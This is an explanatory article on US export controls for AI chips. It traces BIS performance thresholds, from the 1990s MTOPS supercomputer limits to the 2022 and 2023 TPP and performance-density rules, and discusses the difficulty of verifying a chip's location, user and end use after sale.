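# US export controls on AI chips: limits set by chip performance rather than model risk

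## Why the controls measure chips and what has to be verified

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. An export control requires sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train an AI model (produce it from data) and to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It restricts chips based on their performance, so officials do not have to judge the models a buyer might train. Performance here means how fast a chip calculates, how fast it calculates per square millimeter and, in more recent rules, how quickly it exchanges data with memory.

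A laboratory can determine a chip's technical characteristics in an afternoon. If a government also wants to know where the chip ends up, who runs it and for what purpose, it has to find out by other means, mostly after the sale.

### Items, exports and licenses

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use items, meaning those with both commercial and military uses. The regulations center on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes a kind of item, often by its technical specifications. AI chips have their own entry, ECCN 3A090, and 4A090 covers the computers and assemblies that contain them. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list go into a residual class, EAR99, which includes many ordinary consumer and industrial goods.

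Under BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), companies first establish the item's classification code, then its ultimate destination, then the end user and end use. The code gives a reason for control, which the seller looks up on a chart of countries. An X under that reason in the destination's row means the shipment needs a license. Even if the box is blank, the buyer's identity or purpose can trigger a license requirement. Many such buyers are named on the Entity List, which *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes as a register of foreign parties whose activities are, or might be, contrary to US security or foreign policy interests.

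The controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, and a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country, so it can happen without the item moving. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as exports to their final destination. A US-made item stays under the EAR no matter how many times its owners resell it, and the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to many chips made abroad with US technology.

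An export under US jurisdiction needs a license only if a license requirement applies to it. BIS then decides the application according to its license review policy. In October 2022, BIS imposed a license requirement on AI chips going to China and adopted a presumption of denial, under which applicants should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed only the review policy. For chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions. Shipping an H200 to China without a license remained illegal.

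The printed regulations don't reliably show what BIS enforces. In April 2026, the section containing the license requirement and the review policy still included a worldwide licensing scheme for top AI chips, with a computing quota for most countries. That scheme is part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

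### What the October 2022 rule was for

In the preamble to its first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for work such as radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The bureau said China was also using it to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau's remaining concern was AI surveillance tools that process huge amounts of data to monitor and track citizens.

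These activities use very different software. A nuclear simulation is scientific computing and doesn't have to involve AI, while a surveillance system may depend on a model that recognizes faces. All of them need fast chips, and the rule restricts those chips without listing forbidden models or setting a test for them.

BIS also had a practical reason to do more than forbid military sales. Some of its older controls bound Americans only when they knew that their work contributed to a prohibited end use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian research and industry to defense, makes that hard to know. BIS raised this problem when it restricted Americans who support chip manufacturing in China, and it required them to get a license even when they cannot determine the precise end use. The same reasoning extends to the chips themselves, because a performance threshold applies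 whether or not the buyer tells the truth about its plans.

Controls on named companies had their own weakness, because a business might escape them by being sold. Before 2022, Washington had acted mostly against particular Chinese companies, especially Huawei. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not put Honor on the Entity List, and Honor resumed licensing technology from US and foreign partners, according to the Congressional Research Service. Selling a subsidiary does not change a chip's speed, so it does not get around a performance limit, although a chipmaker can design a chip that falls just below the limit.

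Even so, BIS never relied on chip specifications alone. The October 2022 rule also restricted items destined for supercomputers in China, regardless of each part's performance under 3A090, and tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Both measures depend on knowing something about the customer.

### Why hardware is easier to measure than a model

A chip's maker publishes its peak speed, and anyone with the chip and the right equipment can test the figure. BIS's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines that speed with the bit length of the operations. The January 2026 rule requires such testing before chips leave for China under the relaxed policy. A laboratory in the United States has to confirm their TPP, their memory bandwidth and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. The laboratory picks the samples and must have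 no financial interest in any party to the sale.

No equivalent procedure exists for a model at the point of export. When a chip ships, the models it will train do not exist yet, and it may be used for many models over its life. An evaluation, meaning a set of tests of what a model can do, can be run only once the model exists, and by then the developer has a file that is very easy to copy.

Specialists also disagree about what such tests show. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes one such dispute. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, predict its average error fairly well. Some researchers nonetheless reported that skill at particular tasks appeared suddenly as models grew. Critics replied that the jumps came partly from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer to a math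 problem earns no credit. Others answered that getting the answer exactly right is what matters in practice. A license threshold tied to a dangerous skill would be subject to the same dispute. It would also become less reliable over time, because cheap adjustments after training can change how a model behaves, including for the worse.

Sastry and colleagues build a general case on this contrast. They argue that "compute", the field's word for computing power, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from an unusually concentrated supply chain. Detectable means that outsiders can notice it, excludable that someone can keep others from using it, and quantifiable that its amount can be stated in agreed units. They rate compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model:

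| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, but there are concrete reasons for them. Two people cannot use the same processor time at once, whereas a published algorithm spreads freely. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. However, Sastry and colleagues call compute only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities, and a poorer one for some narrow abilities.

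Their argument is about compute in general, but an export control has to deal with transfers of individual chips. This difference affects each property.

Quantifiability is the only one of these properties that a chip has by itself. Its speed and bandwidth are physical characteristics that can be measured on a test bench, regardless of who owns it. But counting the chips that a particular company or country has requires knowing where they went.

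AI chips are easier to detect when they are installed in large numbers. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A cluster of that size needs a substantial building and power supply, so satellite images can help to find it. They cannot find a crate of chips, which needs neither. Even when a data center is visible, seeing it does not reveal which models it hosts, and most large data centers hold general-purpose machines.

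Excludability passes to the buyer with the chip. Before delivery, the maker can refuse to sell and BIS can refuse a license. Afterwards, as Sastry and colleagues observe, whoever possesses the chip can generally decide who else may use it, if only by unplugging it. The government can still punish violations it discovers. Supply chain concentration is also most useful before the sale, because BIS has few firms to deal with at the source. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia has had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors.

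### Item, location, user and use

Enforcement can therefore require checking four things: what the chip is, where it is, who controls it and what it computes. Exporters already answer these questions before a shipment, but the last three answers can change afterwards while the chip stays the same.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip controls assume an ability to check end users and end uses after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through cloud services, but that the controls themselves provide none of these. This is true of the performance thresholds but slightly overstated for the whole regime, because BIS has authority to carry out checks abroad both before it grants a license and after shipment. It is less clear how far those checks can be relied on, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has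 had trouble inspecting even licensed end users in China.

A hypothetical shipment shows how one of the four facts can be established without the others. A US company sells 1,000 identical chips, all well above the 3A090 threshold, to a data-center operator in a European country. In this example, the sale needs no license. A laboratory tests a sample, and the results match the datasheet. If honest paperwork links the sample to the crates, this establishes what the item is, regardless of what happens to the chips later.

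Six months later, the operator sells 400 of the chips to a trader in a second country, who sends them to China. Both shipments are reexports, and the second needs a license, which the trader does not have. The diversion would be hard to notice from outside. At the power rating that Sastry and colleagues use, 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, the whole consignment drew about 1.3 megawatts and the 400 chips about half a megawatt. The largest cloud companies run data centers of more than 100 megawatts. Fifty servers could be hidden in one of those, or in a much smaller building. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry in which makers and resellers would report every transfer of a chip, but they leave open how to put a unique identifier on each chip cheaply.

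Another 200 chips go to a firm across town whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Beijing. The chips hardly move, but the sale is an in-country transfer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a license to supply a company, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS would therefore need to know who owns the firm as well as where the chips are.

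The last 400 chips never leave their racks. The operator rents them out over the internet to changing customers, who may be anywhere. Most AI developers get their computing power this way. For chips sold to China under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires applicants to list remote users connected with eight named jurisdictions, including China, Russia and Iran, and to describe how the buyer will screen its customers. An independent tester provides the laboratory report on the chips, but the information about customers comes from companies that want the sale to go through. An exporter's liability also often depends on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as actual awareness, but a seller deceived by a buyer may still escape liability.

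Use is the hardest of the four to establish. The rented chips might train a translation model one week and simulate a missile's flight the next, but a chip receives only very low-level instructions in either case. Cloud companies hold some evidence in their billing records, power readings and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. The method also would not distinguish a military model from a civilian one, since both would register as training.

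## Supercomputer export limits from the 1990s to 2006

The United States had been licensing computer exports by speed for about thirty years before it did the same with AI chips. In 1991 the Commerce Department began using composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It applied this measure to high performance computers, which ranged from single supercomputers to groups of linked workstations. Weather services used these computers for forecasting, and militaries could use them to simulate nuclear explosions or manage a battlefield.

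Chipmakers calculated a rating for each processor, and computer companies calculated one for each system. The formula counted operations on both short and long numbers and had its own rules for combining processors. *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), explained that the rating was a theoretical peak. A higher rating meant more raw speed in principle, but it did not measure how a given machine actually performed on a given application.

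### The thresholds

In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From January 1996 the Clinton administration set limits by destination, sorting countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy practically nothing. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered about fifty countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limit was lower for military buyers and others linked to weapons proliferation than for civilians.

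The table shows the limits that applied to China and Russia. The later figures also appear in GAO's reviews and in the department's rules, such as *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which BIS issued under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration.

| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
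| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, all of those would have needed a license for export to a military buyer in China, and many would have needed one for export to a civilian buyer there.

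### Why the limit kept rising

Successive administrations tried to keep the limit just above the performance of computers they expected ordinary companies to sell in bulk. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reconstructs how the administration arrived at the August 2000 limit. The fastest mass-market processor then scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one scoring 6,100 by the fall. A computer with four of those would score about 24,000. Manufacturers also expected an eight-processor machine scoring 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the same logic. McLoughlin and Fergusson link it to Intel's Itanium processor, because a popular 32-processor server built with that chip scored 190,000 MTOPS, the same as the new limit.

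Officials gave much less attention to what a buyer could do with the extra speed. By law, the president had to tell Congress about all militarily significant uses of computers up to each new limit and assess their effect on national security. GAO found 22 uses in the president's August 2000 report. A government-sponsored study from two years earlier had listed 172, including 47 that ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the president was freeing from licenses. National security agencies had also given few answers when asked, for that study, which countries could make productive use of such machines. The Defense Department replied that the president's reports gave Congress examples to illustrate that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that many of them would run on almost any computer. GAO maintained that the law required more than examples.

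Clustering was a more basic problem because buyers could purchase ordinary computers separately and link them over a network to work together. By May 1999, Commerce's technical advisers knew of clusters built from readily available components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president chose the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. One Indian facility on the Entity List was already advertising a system made from clustered workstations.

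The laboratory found that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Staff at Los Alamos told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Some problems also do not split into pieces that many machines can solve at once, so a limit on single machines could still matter for them. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective for other problems.

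GAO also reported that government experts and computer companies agreed MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the processor retrieved data from memory or exchanged data with other processors. In December 1997 a group of officials, industry representatives and academics had found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Multiplying one machine's score by the number of machines in a cluster was also wrong, because it left out the time the machines spent distributing work and exchanging results.

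The alternatives also had faults. Commerce's advisers considered counting processors, but specialists could not agree on what counted as a processor. They also considered a standard speed test called Linpack, but its results varied with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any fixed test. A Defense Department official suggested limiting the bandwidth between processor and main memory, which is similar to the memory limits that BIS later applied to AI chips.

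### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulation relies on. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a teraflop being a trillion such operations per second:

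APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the peak rate of each processor in teraflops, and W is its weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole series of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor, so the same peak rate counts three times as much in a vector machine. A vector computer reached the license threshold of 0.75 WT at about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while a computer with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

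BIS intended this difference. Under MTOPS, cheap systems made from mass-market processors had rated the same as specially ordered supercomputers, even though the supercomputers mattered more for national security and the government had a better chance of controlling them. MTOPS also gave credit for operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific performance of ordinary processors by up to a factor of two because even cheap chips had gained multimedia circuits. The bureau described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared over a representative range of applications.

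The new formula also relaxed the control. Every computer at or below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS fell below 0.75 WT, and so did some computers above it. BIS expected license applications for high performance computers to drop by about 90 percent, which meant only six fewer over the next six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) adds that Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase, and that 28 of them would no longer need a license. GAO could not tell from the agencies' records why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other values. Commerce and Defense rejected the criticism, saying that an interagency group had compared data from government, industry, academic and intelligence sources. GAO accepted that the group had collected a great deal of data, but found no step-by-step record that an outsider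 could check.

APP would be a poor measure for AI chips because it ignores operations on the shorter numbers that AI models mostly use. The AI chip thresholds count those operations too.

### Congress requires inspections

While the limit was rising, Congress concluded that it could not rely on a speed figure alone. Under the 1996 policy, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. If they judged that it was, they could ship a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. GAO reported that computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

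Some of the exported computers ended up at weapons research sites. Russia reportedly evaded the license requirement to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

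Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which became law that same month. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 such notices over about thirteen months and objections to 101, mostly because the buyer might have had military or proliferation ties. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received high performance computers without a license. In some cases the exporter withdrew its application and instead sold computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which required no license.

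Section 1213 of the act also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification, a check after delivery, on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country, with or without a license. In the first year the requirement covered 390 computers, and Commerce completed checks on 104, or 27 percent. It checked 21 of 33 in Russia and 20 of 29 in India, but only 1 of 191 in China. China had refused all visits until it reached an arrangement with Washington in June 1998, and 105 of the 191 computers had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required.

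Besides confirming the computer's location, inspectors were to record its serial number, look for upgrades, ask whether anyone had remote access and for what purpose, and consider whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial facility. A favorable result meant that an official had seen the computer on a visit and found nothing inconsistent with the license, or with the exception that had made a license unnecessary. This was good evidence of where the computer was that day but weaker evidence of its use, because the computer could run a different program after the inspectors left. GAO said that the checks confirmed location and verified use only "to the extent practical".

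All 104 completed checks were favorable. The two suspected diversions came up in an unfinished Commerce check, which found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore catch a computer that had gone to the wrong owner, but they could not settle how it was used. Government officials told GAO in 2000 that remote monitoring could not distinguish which applications a computer was running either, and that a user with unsupervised access could tamper with the equipment.

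Commerce complained that the inspections took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis of when that would happen. Congress eased the burden in October 1999 by letting the inspection threshold rise with the threshold for advance notice. Even so, in January 2002 a senior Commerce official put the backlog at about 700 inspections, some for machines too old to be worth controlling. The official also testified that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

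Later evidence on the quality of the visits covers all dual-use goods, not just computers. For fiscal 2000 to 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found completed checks on 428 of the 7,680 licenses for countries of concern, about 6 percent. In 62 cases, agents gave a favorable rating to an item that no agent had seen. Of 25 companies GAO visited, 5 had a copy of the license conditions they were supposed to follow. About two-thirds of the agents surveyed said they had little trouble assessing compliance with conditions on computers, which were among the easier goods to check.

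The inspection requirement remained after August 2000, when the administration dropped the 1996 policy's separate limits for civilian and military buyers, so the need to tell those buyers apart was not the only reason for it. President Clinton recommended repealing the requirement in January 2001, but the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003. Other rules still restricted sales for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, whatever the computer's speed. The speed threshold made it easy to decide which computers to monitor, but Congress still wanted to know who had them and how they were being used.

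### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

The 1998 act covered hundreds of computers a year, and Commerce struggled to visit even those. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 20,000 AI chips at a single site. One visit there could cover many more processors than any inspection in 1998, but inspectors would have to match thousands of serial numbers, and the operator could later remove some of the chips without closing the site. Inspectors today face these problems as well as the old one of getting access.

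Remote use has also become central to the problem. In the 1990s it was one item on the inspectors' list, and licensing officers sometimes asked exporters for details of remote users. Renting is now the usual way to get computing power for AI, so inspectors who visit the chips learn little about who is using them.

Of the differences between the two periods, supply most favors today's controls. The processors that overtook each MTOPS limit were mass-market products. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of them a month, and companies around the world made the equipment for linking them. The US government could not hold the limit below the performance of computers that ordinary shops might soon sell. The supply of the most advanced AI chips is far more concentrated, so BIS has more control over whether they reach the Chinese market at all. A buyer can still link many chips that fall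 below the limit. However, the current rules apply to the chips themselves, so a buyer can no longer avoid a license by assembling a large system from smaller machines if the chips inside them exceed the threshold.

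## The AI chip thresholds of October 2022 and October 2023

The limits on AI chips began as letters to two American companies. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100, which many companies used to train AI models, or its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the filing in which Nvidia told investors. The requirement also covered systems containing either chip, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that AMD, a competitor, faced restrictions too and that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

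BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company without changing the regulations for anyone else. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced Nvidia's letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which covers the risk that an item will reach a military user or serve a military purpose. The legal basis was therefore about customers, but the letter identified the restricted chips by name and performance. Such a sudden requirement can also disrupt work unintentionally. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100 Development* warned that Nvidia might be unable to finish the H100. The government soon authorized the exports needed for that work and allowed Nvidia to continue some support for the A100 until March 1, 2023.

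### The October 2022 test

Six weeks after the letters, BIS published a rule that applied the same two kinds of measurement to every company. Under the first version of ECCN 3A090, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- a processing score of at least 4,800.

The bandwidth figure counted traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except traffic with its working memory. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not comply by limiting bandwidth through a software setting that the customer might reverse.

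The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent a number. AI chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts the two speeds on one scale. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

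The A100 only just met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 percent above the limit. Its interconnect bandwidth was exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 far exceeded both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

The rule also covered chips that work differently from Nvidia's: optical circuits, which calculate with light, and analog circuits, which use continuously varying electrical signals. It assigned analog circuits a notional bit length of 8. A chip that combined several kinds of circuit received the sum of their scores. ECCN 4A090 also covered any general-purpose computer containing at least one restricted chip. When a commenter later asked BIS to exempt civilian machines with a single restricted chip, the bureau refused because exporters could have used such machines to get around the chip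 limit.

Requiring both conditions kept many fast consumer products outside the rule. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card launched that same month, exceeds the processing limit with a score of about 5,300, but it exchanges data with the rest of the computer at only about 64 GB/s. This makes it poorly suited to the large groups of tightly linked chips that developers use to train the biggest models.

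The same requirement let Nvidia keep selling in China simply by reducing its chips' interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia introduced the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has an interconnect bandwidth of 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a version of the H100 modified in the same way. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could generally ship it to China without a license because its bandwidth was below the threshold.

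These sales were legal and commercially important. Platform Aeronaut's *NVDA 3Q23 transcript* records Nvidia telling investors in November 2022 that the restrictions had affected its latest quarter. But alternative products for China had largely made up for the lost sales, according to the investor site StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Data-center revenue for the quarter was $3.83 billion, up 31 percent from a year earlier.

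### A separate control on supercomputers

An A800 could still need a license if it was going into a large enough installation, because the October 2022 rule included an end-use control for supercomputers in China. That control covered many chips and computers below the 3A090 limits.

BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. A room 10 feet high, 64 feet wide and 65 feet long has that volume. An A800 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a system would need just over 5,100 of them to qualify. The chips had to work together in one place, and BIS explained in 2023 that computers linked over the internet across long distances would not count.

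The numerical definition of a supercomputer applies to the customer's whole facility. A seller can find its own chip's speed on a datasheet, but to know whether 1,000 of those chips will complete a supercomputer, it also has to know what the customer already owns, what other suppliers are sending and how the customer will connect it all. The control applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the end use.

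Exporters told BIS that the supercomputer control was hard to apply. One pointed out that it could block even an ordinary laptop if somebody used it in a supercomputer. Another asked for a public list of supercomputer sites because checking every transaction was a heavy burden. In reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defended its definition of a supercomputer and promised to keep adding supercomputer organizations to the Entity List. It did not expect sellers to collect statements from every computer user in China, but they had to assess the information they received in the normal course of business and investigate further if something looked suspicious.

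BIS predicted about 1,600 additional license applications a year from the new chip and computer entries. It predicted only five from the section containing the supercomputer control, even though that section also restricted supplies to advanced chip factories. Sellers who did not know about a supercomputer project had no reason to apply, so the low estimate does not show how many China was building.

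### Why BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth

In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips outside its first limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 had slower connections to other chips than the originals did, but they kept all the arithmetic speed that made the originals valuable for AI. A slower connection makes training less efficient because chips spend more time waiting for each other's results. Engineers can reduce the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they continue calculating.

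The revised rule therefore removed the interconnect condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and its analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In a reply to a commenter in the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that it was retaining the interconnect bandwidth parameter, but the control text that follows contains no bandwidth limit for 3A090.

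Removing the condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, since both scored above 4,800. It would not have stopped a company from selling smaller chips in larger numbers. BIS could have lowered the processing limit to 1,600 to prevent this. But according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, that limit would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to restrict.

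BIS instead combined the lower limit with performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its silicon area. A dense chip performs a lot of arithmetic in a small space, which usually means a more advanced design or a more advanced factory. Such chips also tend to use less energy per operation, so training a large model on them costs less. Density therefore helps separate a small modern chip from a large old one with the same total speed.

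If a designer divided the A100, which measures 826 square millimeters, into three identical chips, each would have a processing score of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimeters. Each chip's score would be far below 4,800, but its density would be about 6.0, the same as the A100's. The revised rule restricts these chips because it covers chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92.

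Dividing the A100 into four would produce chips scoring 1,248 each, below every limit in the revised rule, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips. The manufacturer could not avoid the limits by mounting all four on one circuit board for the buyer. CSET notes that exporters must calculate the figures for the highest level of integration, up to and including a board, so the four together would again score 4,992.

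### Calculating total processing performance and density

Commenters had complained that the first rule did not define "operation" well enough. The rule counted arithmetic on whole numbers and fractions and the manipulation of individual bits, which one commenter thought might include almost any data processing. The same commenter asked about components for routers and switches. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment, and it rewrote the calculation with help from its technical advisers.

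The revised score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The 312 trillion operations per second listed on a datasheet already include the factor of 2, so doubling that figure would overstate the TPP.

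Other details of the definition can also change the result:

- **Bit length:** Exporters use the longest input to the multiplication. The 2022 text referred to the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and store the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading of the old text could have doubled the A100's score to 9,984.
- **Choice of operation:** If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The A100 scores 4,992 at both 8 and 16 bits but only 1,248 at 64 bits (19.5 × 64).
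- **Sparse matrices:** Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and manufacturers often advertise a speed twice as high for data arranged to allow this. Only the ordinary "dense" speed counts.
- **Theoretical peak:** The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, even if real programs never reach it. Chips with several processing units receive the sum of their scores.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon on which a factory prints circuits. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Factories typically use them in processes of 16 nanometers and below. A Commerce official clarified in November 2023 that each entire logic die counts, including the parts that store data temporarily, but separate memory stacks do not.

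Under these definitions, a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's density by packaging it with extra memory or with cheap silicon from an older process, since neither adds to the applicable area. It can, however, lower density by switching off part of a large, modern die, which reduces TPP but leaves the area unchanged. Chipmakers often disable circuits during testing and packaging, so a bare die can score higher than the finished chip made from it, as CSET points out.

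The October 2023 rule then sorted chips into two paragraphs:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data-center chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any one row. The most powerful chips, covered by paragraph .a, need an ordinary license for export to China, which BIS presumes it will refuse. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems. These may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to export without a license under certain conditions.

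BIS also required licenses for 43 more countries by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For countries outside Country Group D:5, BIS presumed that it would approve most applications unless they involved a company with its headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a license to send H100 chips to a subsidiary of China's Alibaba in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a subsidiary of France's OVHcloud there.

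### Which Nvidia chips the limits caught

The table applies the two tests to eight Nvidia products, using the company's advertised speeds and sizes. TPP and density are rounded, and the H100 and H800 figures are for the fastest standard server modules.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
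| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Inside | License |
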